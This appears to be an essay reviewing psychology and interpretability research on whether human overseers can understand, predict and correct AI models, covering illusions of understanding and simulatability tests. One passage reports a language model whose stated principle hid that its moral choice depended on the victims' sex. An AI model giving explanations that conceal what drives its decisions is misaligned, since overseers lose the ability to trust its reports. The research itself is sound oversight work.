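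If overseeing an AI system is like running the factory, these results count against both of the stronger forms of the simulatability criterion. Some people controlled a system they could not simulate, and others became better at simulating it without becoming better at controlling it. However, the people who ran the factory did far worse than an overseer of a dangerous system would have to do. When Buchner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 38 students, the average student was within 1,000 tons of the target on only about nine of the last 30 turns.

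Later researchers also disputed what the volunteers had failed to learn. One suggestion was that they had built up a kind of look-up table of what had worked in particular situations. Dienes and Berry describe two experiments that support this. In one, people answered questions such as how many workers to employ next after 400 workers had produced 8,000 tons. They did better when the situation came from their own time as manager and the target was the one they had practised with. When shown situations they had previously got right, they gave the same answer 57% of the time. In the other, people did no better than chance in situations they had not met. So the volunteers did know something about the factory, but the original questions mostly did not test that knowledge.

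The factory has only 144 combinations of previous output and workforce, so a patient person could memorise them all. That person would pass any test of forward simulation on the factory and could predict the effect of any change in the workforce. But if the owners bought machines that doubled each worker's contribution, the memorised table would be useless, whereas someone who knew the equation would only need to change the 2 to a 4. A language model can receive far more inputs than anyone could memorise, so its overseer needs knowledge more like the equation than the table.

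Buchner and colleagues had another explanation for why good managers sometimes answered questions worse than bad ones. Someone who keeps the factory near its target sees fewer different situations than someone who keeps missing it. In the researchers' first experiment, students who spent more of the second half on target had seen fewer different situations (a correlation of −0.40), and those who had seen more situations answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 56% of questions about situations they had met and 39% of questions about situations they had not.

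A second experiment only partly supported this. The researchers gave some students a new target every 20 turns so that they would see more of how the factory behaved. These students met about 40 different situations, compared with 31 for students whose target stayed the same, but they answered fewer questions correctly. Variety alone was evidently not enough to teach people how the factory worked. The students with changing targets had apparently remembered less about each situation, though they did know the extremes, where the answer is easy because the largest possible workforce always leads to the largest possible output.

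People's goals may matter more. Geddes (1997), in *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning*, used another of Berry and Broadbent's systems, a simulated person whose mood ranges from "very rude" to "loving" depending on how the volunteer behaves. Volunteers who had to keep this person in a particular mood learned individual cases, as the factory managers had. Those whose only task was to look for the pattern learned the rule and could describe it. They could also apply it to a rather different system, if that system was no more complex. A further experiment indicated that this was not simply because they had seen a wider range of cases.

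This seems to conflict with an earlier experiment that Dienes and Berry recount, in which advice to work out the rule made people worse at controlling the simulated person. But the advice hurt only when the simulated person reacted to the volunteer's previous entry instead of the latest one, which made the rule hard to spot. Without this delay, the advice helped. Volunteers in the earlier study also still had a target to hit, which may have left them little freedom to experiment.

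The safest lesson for oversight is probably that what people learn about a system depends on how they learn it. An operator who keeps a system working well will see few of its failures, and may know little about how it behaves when it fails. Watching may not help much either, since volunteers who had watched someone else run the sugar factory were no better at running it, except when the rule was easy to spot. Auditors who can try unusual inputs without having to keep a service running are better placed to find general rules. To check whether auditors have found one, researchers should test them on inputs that differ in kind from the examples they learned from.

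### When knowing the mechanism helps

Teaching people how the factory worked did little to improve their control of it, but similar teaching can be very useful. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, asked 40 people to learn ten procedures for operating a control panel. The aim was always to make the same light flash, and eight of the procedures dealt with malfunctions. Half of the people learned the steps by rote. The other half first learned that the panel controlled a "phaser bank" on the starship Enterprise, and studied a diagram of how energy flowed from the ship through a booster to two accumulators, and from there to the phasers. They had to pass a quiz on this before starting the procedures.

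The people who knew the diagram learned each procedure 28% faster on average. In three later tests, the last a week afterwards, they followed a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the other group. People who knew the diagram were also much more likely to leave out the unnecessary steps in some procedures. However, learning the diagram took about 19 minutes and saved only about 13 minutes on the ten procedures. Knowing the mechanism would therefore be worth the time mainly for someone who uses the device for a long time or has to deal with faults that nobody has written a procedure for.

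In a second experiment, people had to work out the procedures while thinking aloud. Those who knew the diagram reasoned from it and needed almost the minimum time. The others used trial and error and found procedures that were about as good, though with much more effort. So people could succeed on this panel without understanding it. But trial and error is only acceptable when errors do little harm, and an overseer may not be able to let a system fail repeatedly to learn how to stop it.

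Knowing the diagram did not always help. In one case, a light showed that the main accumulator was working, so if the phasers failed to fire, the phasers themselves had to be broken. Most people in both groups still tried the second accumulator. People who knew the diagram were also about three times as likely as the others to wrongly conclude that the device could not work and give up without pressing the firing button.

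Kieras and Bovair argue that knowing how a device works helps only if people can use the knowledge to infer what to do, and that the knowledge can be shallow. Their volunteers never learned how an accumulator works, and the story about the starship was fiction, but the diagram correctly showed which part fed which. This may be why teaching worked better here than in the sugar factory. People with the diagram could usually read off the next step, whereas people who knew the principles of the factory still had to work out how many workers to use on each turn. Having to talk while working may have pushed them to work this out from the principles.

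By the same reasoning, descriptions of components would be most useful to an overseer if they explained how each component connects to other parts. But a developer working on the imaginary scan tool may not need to know how the network detects a metal implant, just as the volunteers did not need to know what was inside an accumulator.

### Putting the parts together

People can easily follow a diagram with a handful of parts, but they soon struggle as the number of parts grows. Hegarty's *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning* reviews experiments in which people looked at a drawing of ropes and pulleys and worked out how each part would move when someone pulled the free end. They started from the pull and inferred the motion of one part after another, rather than picturing the whole system moving at once. They took longer to reach parts further along the chain, and they looked at the part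 in question and the parts before it but not at those after it. People with weaker spatial skills made most of their mistakes on the later parts.

Hegarty reproduced this pattern in a computer simulation of a person reasoning about two pulleys, a weight and five stretches of rope. When the simulation had only enough memory to hold three parts in full, it stopped halfway, at the fourth stretch of rope. It finished when it had room for four, or when it had room for three and discarded each result once it was no longer needed. People can save memory by drawing arrows on the diagram. Those with weaker spatial skills who did so made fewer errors, although only about half of the people allowed to make notes made any.

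*Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning* (Munoz Rubke, 2025) points out that people also use rules of thumb. One such rule is that two pulleys joined by an uncrossed belt turn in the same direction. People who work on many problems with rows of gears notice that every other gear turns the same way, and then no longer have to picture the gears. These rules make prediction quick and accurate, but only for the kind of system they came from. For example, three gears that all touch one another cannot turn, and someone who applied the rule for rows might not notice.

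In a neural network, early components influence later ones, which influence others in turn. If people trace these effects as they trace ropes and pulleys, they will tend to make mistakes towards the end of the chain. Mistakes there are a problem because features in the last layers often affect the output most directly. Software could help by recording each intermediate result, as the arrows on the diagram did.

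Notes help less when a system does not divide into steps. Suppose a feature makes a model more likely to refuse a request, but only when a second feature is inactive, and a third feature reverses this pattern in some contexts. Predicting the first feature's effect requires considering all three at once. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and colleagues gave 30 academics and graduate students bar charts of made-up data and asked them to complete verbal descriptions to fit the charts. Accuracy and speed fell significantly when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four. One participant, quoted in the University of Queensland's *How much information too much information* (2005), said of the four-variable problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." With five variables, people did no better than chance.

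The participants were used to reading this kind of data, so most overseers would probably not do better. But the experiment was designed to make it hard to split a problem into smaller ones. In practice, people can often treat several variables as one, for instance by thinking of "a dangerous request" instead of the five features that detect it. How well an overseer can predict a model will therefore depend on whether its features can be grouped without losing anything important.

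People can mispredict a system with only two quantities if the effects build up over time. *Building Blocks of Dynamic Systems* describes an experiment in which Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed MIT graduate students how fast water was flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to sketch how the amount of water would change. Only 36% got it right. A later task used a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute. Suppose 30 people enter and 10 leave in one minute, and 20 enter and 15 leave in the next. Fewer people are arriving and more are leaving, but the store is still filling up because arrivals exceed departures.

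In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) report experiments in which many people wrongly assumed that a total would follow the same pattern as the flow, so that a store would be fullest when arrivals peaked. They call this a fundamental error of reasoning, and concluded that it was not explained by people misreading graphs, lacking motivation or knowing too little about the situation.

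Someone reading a language model's internals could easily make the same error. In most such models, each layer adds its results to a running total that it passes to the next layer. If successive layers add 5, 3 and 1 to the model's score for "yes", each contribution is smaller than the one before, but the score has risen to 9. An auditor who saw the contributions shrink might think the score was falling. The experiments on accumulation involved bathtubs and shops, so whether auditors make this mistake is an open question, though it would be easy to test.

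Professionals who know a system well can still mispredict its rarer states. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots work with cockpit automation, which has many modes and can switch between them without a new command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. Pilots managed routine flights well, but many had gaps in their knowledge of how the modes worked together, often without realising it. These gaps tended to show in unusual situations where time was short. The modes worked as designed, but pilots were surprised by which mode was in control, or by what it would do in circumstances they had seldom met. An overseer who predicts components accurately on ordinary inputs could have the same problem with a rare combination of features.

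### From a few components to many

Developers can make the overseer's task easier by building models in which fewer components matter. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, did this with the last layer of an image classifier. This layer gives each possible label a score by adding up the activations of 2,048 components, which they call deep features, each multiplied by a weight:

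score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈f₂₀₄₈

When the layer was retrained with a penalty on its weights, most of them became zero. About 20 to 30 features per label were enough to keep most of the accuracy. In one classifier, accuracy fell from 74% to 72%.

Wong and colleagues tested whether people could predict the simpler model by showing crowd workers five of the features it used for one label, with each feature's weight. The workers saw pictures illustrating what each feature responded to but were not told what the label was. They then had to choose which of three photographs the model gave the highest probability for that label. They were right 63% of the time with the simpler model and 36% with the original layer, while guessing would give 33%.

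Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 45% of trials with the simpler layer and 3% with the original one. They did equally well whether or not the correct photograph really belonged to the label, so they weren't just recognising a typical object. This is encouraging for oversight, which depends on predicting a model's errors as well as its correct outputs.

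The workers probably did badly with the original layer because its decisions do not depend much on any five features. When the researchers kept only the ten most heavily weighted features for each label, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 74% to 58%, while the simpler one's fell only from 72% to 70%. A person could therefore have understood every feature on the screen perfectly and still have known little about the original model's answer. Changing the model solved this problem, which better descriptions of the features would not have done.

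The test was still much easier than predicting the classifier's actual answer, which depends on the scores of all 1,000 labels. It also involved a simple sum, in which each feature has the same effect regardless of the others' values. The features come from a deep network that is as complicated as before, so the workers could learn how the model combined its features but not how it computed them.

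Wong and colleagues also used the method to predict the effect of changing an input. They examined a language model that detects toxic comments, which its developers had retrained to stop treating words for religions and other identities as signs of toxicity. In a version with a simplified last layer, identity words made up 43% of the words displayed for the features that counted against toxicity. This suggested that the retraining had overcorrected and that adding an identity word would make the model classify an insult as harmless. When the researchers added "christianity" to some toxic comments, the model stopped classifying them as toxic. In one example, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.45, below the toxicity threshold of 0.5. The researchers needed only a short list of components to make this prediction, which is of the kind Woodward's account requires.

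Most models do not depend on so few components, and small errors add up quickly when a person has to follow many. Suppose an overseer has to predict 50 components and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 50 right on a given input is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. With 20 components the chance would be 36%, and with five it would be 77%. To have a 95% chance of getting all 50 right, the overseer would have to predict each one correctly about 99.9% of the time.

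This calculation may make the task look harder than it is. Errors are unlikely to be independent, because an odd input will tend to confuse a person about many components at once. In the extreme case, all the errors would fall on the same 5% of inputs, and the overseer would get everything right on the other 95%. The overseer also may not need to predict every component correctly. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever at least 25 of 50 features are active. If 35 are active, someone who gets two or three of them wrong will still correctly predict a refusal.

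It may also make the task look too easy. If the errors were spread as evenly as possible, every input would have two or three, and the overseer would never get all 50 components right. An accuracy of 95% is also optimistic. Neither the crowd workers who compared extreme images nor the medical experts who read descriptions reached it, although both tests left out the hardest cases. An overseer who predicted every activation correctly would still have to work out their combined effect, which people find very hard once more than a few features interact. If the errors do cluster on odd inputs, the overseer will have a better record overall but will be wrong about many components at once on just the inputs where a model is most likely to do something unexpected.

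## Why do people think they understand a system better than they do?

People tend to judge how well they understand a system by how familiar its parts seem, and they seldom check by trying to explain how the parts work together. This makes it harder for overseers to notice when they need help. People also use the feeling of understanding to decide when to stop looking. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) points out that this signal is useful even if it is unreliable, because full understanding takes a lot of time and may be out of reach. But an auditor who gets the feeling prematurely will stop inspecting a model too soon.

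### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overrate their ability to explain how things work, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth. They first taught people to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The experiment then had four steps, which Ylikoski and a later study, *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe:

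1. People rated how well they understood the workings of many items, 48 in one version, such as a zipper and a can opener.
2. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of a few of the items and rated their understanding again.
3. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and gave another rating.
4. They read an expert's explanation and, in light of it, rated how much they had known at the start.

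Ratings dropped strongly over these steps, according to Ylikoski, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew.

The illusion was mostly limited to explanations. According to the summary in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011), it was absent for procedures, such as cooking a dish, and much weaker for facts, such as the names of capitals, and for stories, such as film plots. General overconfidence would not easily explain this difference.

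In experiments published in 2006, the University of Liverpool psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested people's knowledge of how a bicycle works. Lawson gave 81 people a sketch of a bicycle and asked them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. Few of them cycled often, though nearly everyone in the research had learned to ride. In this group, 44% made at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. The most common mistake was misplacing the chain, usually by running it around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Poor drawing skills do not explain the mistakes, because 40% also made one when they only had to pick the right picture out of four.

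These people rated their knowledge of how bicycles work at 4.6 out of 7 before the task and 4.5 after it. Nobody had told them which answers were wrong, which may be why their mistakes hardly affected their confidence. Experience helped a great deal, since only 9% of 68 keen cyclists made a drawing mistake. Seeing a real bicycle helped almost as much, since 16% of a group of non-experts who could look at one made a drawing mistake.

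### Mistaking names for mechanisms

That last result fits one of the four causes Rozenblit and Keil proposed, which is that people mistake what they can see by looking at an object for what they remember about it. They can see where the chain goes whenever they look at a bicycle, so they assume they know this from memory.

Another proposed cause, which is more important for interpretability, is that people confuse labels with mechanisms. Most complex systems have parts within parts. For example, a car has brakes, and the brakes have lines and pads. Someone can name the brakes and say what they are for without knowing how they work, but may feel a rush of insight and assume that they also understand the levels below.

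The remaining causes involve a lack of feedback. People can easily tell whether they have named a capital, but they are much less sure what a complete explanation of how a car works would contain, so they can't tell how much their own leaves out. They also rarely have to explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from.

### How much of the illusion is real?

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people overrate their understanding partly because of how researchers word the first question. When asked how well they understand a zipper, people may think about what it is for and how to use it. Researchers then ask them to explain how the parts work, which is harder. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* makes a similar point about everyday speech. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants instructions,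 not an account of short-range radio.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had 83 students rate 15 devices and explain two of them, a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some students rated their general understanding of each device, and others rated how deeply they understood its physical and mechanical workings. The more specific question made the illusion of understanding much smaller for the zipper and removed it for the pump. The groups were small, and nobody scored the explanations independently, but the result suggests a simple precaution. Someone who wants to know whether an auditor understands a feature should ask how the feature affects the output, not just whether the auditor understands it. An overseer who answers the easier, general question without noticing can still be overconfident about the harder, specific one.

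An attempt in the same experiment to improve people's explanations failed. Some students listed things similar to a device they were about to explain and compared them with it. For the zipper, they often named buttons and Velcro but seldom mentioned how any of these hold things together. Their ratings then fell further than other students' ratings. They may have realised how much there was to explain, or the harder task may have made them feel less capable.

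Researchers also disagree about what it shows when people lower their ratings of their own understanding. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had people explain one thing and then re-rate their understanding of six. After trying to explain how a zipper works, people also reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. In one experiment, some people copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything, and their ratings fell about half as much as the explainers' ratings did.

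Part of the drop in people's ratings of their own understanding in other experiments may therefore come from answering the same question twice. Trying to explain something does lower ratings further, but Meyers and colleagues think people may generalise from one failure to everything they know. If so, the drop does not show that people have found the specific gaps in their knowledge. An overseer needs to find those gaps to know which parts of a model to examine again.

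Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, still found the basic effect for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion. This is mildly reassuring, since overseers need the authority to act.

*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013) reported that explaining a policy in detail made people's views about it more moderate. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* described three preregistered replications that failed to confirm this. So even if explaining a model makes overseers less sure they understand it, their decisions may not change.

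### Relying on people who know more

Keil later argued in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that shallow understanding is often good enough. He points out that scientists have gaps in their knowledge too. Most cognitive scientists who use brain scanners know little about how the machines process signals, and rely on colleagues who understand this. In Keil's view, science succeeds because researchers know roughly who is an expert on what, and when to defer to them. Ordinary people do something similar, and experiments suggest that even young children have some sense of which subjects have real experts.

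This is a good defence of knowing little about zippers, because somebody knows how they work, but it is less convincing for neural networks. A hospital using the imaginary scan tool could ask the developers what a feature does, but they might know only its description, which a language model might have written. Deferring to others works only if one of them understands the feature or can find out what it does.

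Experts may also be subject to the illusion. Ylikoski gives several reasons to think scientists are. They use the same cognitive mechanisms as everyone else, and unlike Rozenblit and Keil's participants, they usually have no correct explanation to compare with their own. They have to judge specialists in fields they know little about, and those specialists have reasons to overstate how much they understand. Journals give authors many rules for reporting data and methods but none for presenting explanations.

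Ylikoski offers these as hypotheses and found little research that tests them. Expertise helps in some cases, as it did for the keen cyclists. But bicycle owners get frequent feedback, especially when something breaks, whereas theories about the inside of a language model can go unchallenged for much longer.

Ylikoski suggests that scientists who have worked hard to master a theory may confuse understanding the theory with understanding what it is about. This applies particularly well to interpretability, where a researcher could know every feature in an autoencoder's dictionary and feel that they understood the model. But the dictionary is only a tool for studying the model, and it leaves out part of what the model does.

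### Explanations of AI systems

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people reading explanations of an AI system. Participants imagined lending money through a website, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts about them. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with colours showing how much each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a starting figure of 32%.

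The study involved 107 crowd workers and, separately, 40 people whom a moderator guided through it by video call. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant that they thought they knew which facts mattered more than others, and a rating of 7 meant that they also thought they knew how much each value mattered and how the facts interacted. The average ratings were:

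| When people gave the rating | Crowd workers | Moderated participants |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking a prediction test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations raised the crowd workers' average rating of their own understanding by 0.42 points, but by the end it had fallen by 1.11 points, to below its initial level. Writing down how the model works lowered the ratings significantly only among the moderated participants, who also spent longer on the task.

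In six of the test's eight questions, participants had to say which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall in. In the other two, they had to pick which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Crowd workers got 2.66 right on average and moderated participants 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. People had learned something from the table, but apparently less than they thought, since two-thirds of the crowd workers lowered their rating when they saw their results.

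Six participants thought aloud in moderated sessions, and their comments suggest where people went wrong. They understood the explanations of individual predictions but struggled to turn them into general rules. For example, one concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, without noticing that another fact also affected the prediction. Everyone realised that the facts interacted, but they often misjudged how much.

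Chromik and colleagues had no comparison group that rated its understanding repeatedly without taking the test. But the crowd workers' ratings had hardly changed in the two previous rounds, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the final drop of about one point. Disappointment may have caused some of the drop, since it can make people underrate what they know.

How people receive an explanation may matter as well as what it contains. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could answer four questions, then wrote explanations and rated them. One group first put the questions to a version of ChatGPT that gave answers the researchers had checked in advance. A second group read the same texts without a chatbot, and a third received nothing. The chatbot group's ratings of their own explanations fell furthest below their predictions, and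 their explanations were less accurate than the second group's.

Both groups had the same information, so the content of the chatbot's answers does not explain the difference between them. People may treat knowledge they can easily look up as knowledge they already have, which *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests may happen with search engines and AI systems. An auditor who asks a chatbot to explain another model's features could make the same mistake. But the experiment was fairly small, with 102 students in three groups, and it is weaker evidence about auditors who read descriptions from a list, because they are more like the second group, which read texts.

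### A list of named features

A list of feature descriptions seems likely to produce the illusion, because it resembles the situations that Rozenblit and Keil thought were responsible. This is an inference from experiments that tested people on devices and loan predictions, not features.

Suppose a developer of the scan tool opens a list of features with names such as "metal implants", "edge of the skull" and "image noise". These are familiar names and sensible things for the tool to detect, so the developer may feel they understand how it works. But the list doesn't show how the tool combines these features to decide whether there is bleeding. The developer can also look up any feature on the screen, and so may not notice how little they could explain without it. Nobody has set out what a complete explanation of the tool would contain, and the developer may never have had to give one.

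People may overrate their understanding of a system more when they can see its parts. Rozenblit and Keil expected this overconfidence to be greater for devices with visible parts, such as zippers, than for devices with hidden ones, such as computers. A neural network without descriptions of its parts is like the computer, and most people who look at its millions of numbers will realise that they don't understand them. Descriptions make the parts visible and add real knowledge, but they could increase people's confidence more than their understanding.

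Descriptions of a model's features may not make auditors overestimate how well they understand the model. Interpretability researchers know that descriptions often fail, so they may be more cautious than people rating how well they understand a zipper. A description might also remind them how many other features they have not examined. An experiment could test this by giving auditors the same features, labelled with either names or only numbers, and asking how well they understand how the model reaches its answers. The auditors would then explain the process step by step and rate their understanding again. Another group should copy out some text instead of explaining, because answering twice can lower ratings by itself.

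### What a prediction test corrects

Chromik and colleagues' results also support an argument for simulatability. The crowd workers became more modest once they had tried to predict the model and seen how often they were wrong. Prediction tests could correct overseers in the same way before anything goes wrong. Heck (2026) similarly argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and that researchers can uncover their illusions by using formal models and preregistration (recording their plans and hypotheses before collecting data).

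Testing whether overseers can simulate a component gives them a chance to be wrong, which a list of descriptions does not. But they have to see their results. Taking the test did not lower people's ratings of their own understanding in either of Chromik and colleagues' groups, just as drawing a bicycle that could not work hardly lowered the ratings of Lawson's participants.

Overseers also have to take the test themselves. If a language model makes the predictions, an auditor who sees only the description and the simulation score has no mistakes of their own to learn from. A score of 0.9 next to the words "metal implants" could make the auditor more confident, even though it measures only the language model's predictions.

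An auditor who sees their test results learns only about what the test covered. They might correctly predict on 28 of 30 scans whether the "metal implants" feature is active, but wrongly believe that it helps the tool ignore the streaks that metal causes, when it actually makes the tool miss bleeds. Nothing in the test would challenge this belief, and the good result might strengthen it. Lawson's keen cyclists, who did well, raised their average rating slightly after the task, from 5.4 to 5.6. Meyers and colleagues found that doubt can spread from one subject to another, but they did not test whether success makes people more confident about things they have not been tested on.

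Ylikoski treats prediction, successful intervention and explanation as three ways to demonstrate understanding, so overseers could take a test that includes all three. Explanations are the hardest to mark, because an explanation of a zipper can be checked against an expert's, but there may be no expert account of a feature. Researchers can partly get around this by experimenting on the model. The auditor would write down each step by which they think the feature affects the output, and predict what will happen when someone changes its activation. In this case they would predict that switching the feature off makes the tool less accurate on scans with implants, but the tool would find more bleeds. The experiment would expose mistaken beliefs that the auditor had written down, but it would not reveal an influence that had never occurred to them, such as a second feature that also hides bleeds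 but only in scans without metal, unless somebody else thought to test for it.

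## Does being able to predict a model help people catch its mistakes?

Prediction tests help overseers learn the limits of their knowledge of a model. But an overseer's main job is to catch mistakes, and someone can be good at predicting a model without being good at noticing when it is wrong. Experiments on these two skills mostly use whole models, because people can check a model's answer against the truth, whereas a component's activation is neither right nor wrong by itself. The results so far suggest that explanations help people predict models only a little, and that the explanations that make a model easiest to predict do not always help people catch its mistakes.

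### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Researchers often test this by having people predict a model's behaviour twice, first without explanations and then with them. Hong and Roth take this design from a 2020 study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. The first round matters because people may predict an easy model well without any explanation.

Hong and Roth tested 28 people on GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and 63.4% with it. The difference is about 15 correct predictions in 700 and could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

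Explanations helped most when they contained a rule that people could apply to the follow-up question. They could also mislead people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's answer.

The gain also depended on how the researchers made the follow-up questions. When they added a relevant fact to the original question, people's accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When language models wrote the follow-ups, accuracy hardly changed, and for one of the three models it fell from 56% to 54%. These differences are uncertain because there were only 100 predictions per type of question, but language models that did the same task also gained more on some types than on others. A researcher could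 therefore make explanations look more or less useful by choosing different questions.

Explanations appeared to help language models far more than people. A weaker language model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger one probably gained less because it already predicted fairly well without help. These models could decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so its gains are a poor guide to how much people would benefit.

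The largest recent study used only language models as predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models judge cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five language models then predicted each model's answers on cases that differed in one or two facts. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

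gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations can contain information about the model that an outside observer would not have.

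However, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, explaining that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An overseer who believed the explanation would not have suspected that the choice depended on the victims' sex.

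Explanations can also improve predictions without revealing much about the model being predicted. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had a language model predict how other models would answer questions about a passage. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Seeing the sentence that had most influenced the model's answer raised it by 10 to 17 points, while seeing the most influential word made almost no difference. But when the predictor used one model's reasoning to predict the other models, the gain was still 18 points on average, compared with 24 points for the model that had produced the reasoning. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage rather than the model. Poché and colleagues found a similar shortcut in simulators that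 predicted a classifier by solving its task themselves. A predictor who takes this shortcut learns little about the mistakes particular to one model.

### Pricing apartments with a visible model

The most thorough experiments on whether predictable models help people catch mistakes involved apartment prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online for four preregistered experiments. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with the help of a simple model. One version of the model used two facts about each apartment:

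price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version of the model used eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment in the experiments. Some participants could see the numbers in the formula and others saw only the predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

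The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, the participants with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price.

Seeing the model's formula made the model easier to predict only when the formula was simple enough. People who could see the two-input formula predicted the model best, with an average error about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than the other groups', which is a large effect. People who could see the eight-input formula did worst, even compared with people who could not see any formula.

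On ordinary apartments, people who could see the two-input formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people whose eight-input formula was hidden. People with either model did better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

The final apartments tested whether people could correct a large mistake by the model. Its formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. People without a model gave much lower estimates on average than people with one. Among people with a model, those who could see the formula stayed closer to its inflated price than those who could not.

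The table below shows the size of this effect for the same apartment in all four experiments. The figures are standard deviations of people's answers, calculated from the test statistics that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report.

| Experiment | How much closer people stayed to the inflated price when they could see the formula |
|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices cut to a tenth | 0.34 |
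| 3. People gave their own estimates before hearing about the model | 0.01 |
| 4. No warning about unusual apartments | 0.37 |
| 4. Warning about unusual apartments | 0.00 |

These effects are small to moderate. An effect of 0.37 means that about 64% of the people who saw the formula would stay closer to the inflated price than the average person who did not. The effect was less clear for a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-input model priced at $1.19 million. In the first two experiments, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's price for this apartment, although those who saw it made larger errors in estimating the sale price.

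Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd layout because the formula gave them too much to look at. The third experiment fits this explanation. Participants estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, which gave them a reason to study each apartment, and seeing the formula was no longer a disadvantage. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For the three-bathroom apartment, the message removed the disadvantage. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, it reduced the disadvantage from 0.35 to 0.16, which was no longer statistically significant.

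Another possible cause is that people set their own prices close to what they guessed the model would predict. People who could see the formula correctly guessed that the model would price the three-bathroom apartment too high. People who could not see it often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower than its actual prediction, which may have led them to a more sensible price. This can't be the whole explanation, because nobody in the fourth experiment had to predict the model, and seeing the formula was still a disadvantage when people got no warning.

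A subtler problem is that an overseer who has learned to think like a model may find its mistakes reasonable. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had learned the two-input formula began to price apartments as the model did, so their first estimates were closer to the model's predictions even before they saw them. Baum and Laux's imaginary clinician, who adopts a warning system's way of assessing risk, has the same problem.

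These experiments show that the presentation that best helps people predict a model may not be the one that best helps them oversee it. They don't prove that being good at predicting a model makes people worse at correcting it. Seeing the formula improved people's predictions but also gave them more to read, and the experiments cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

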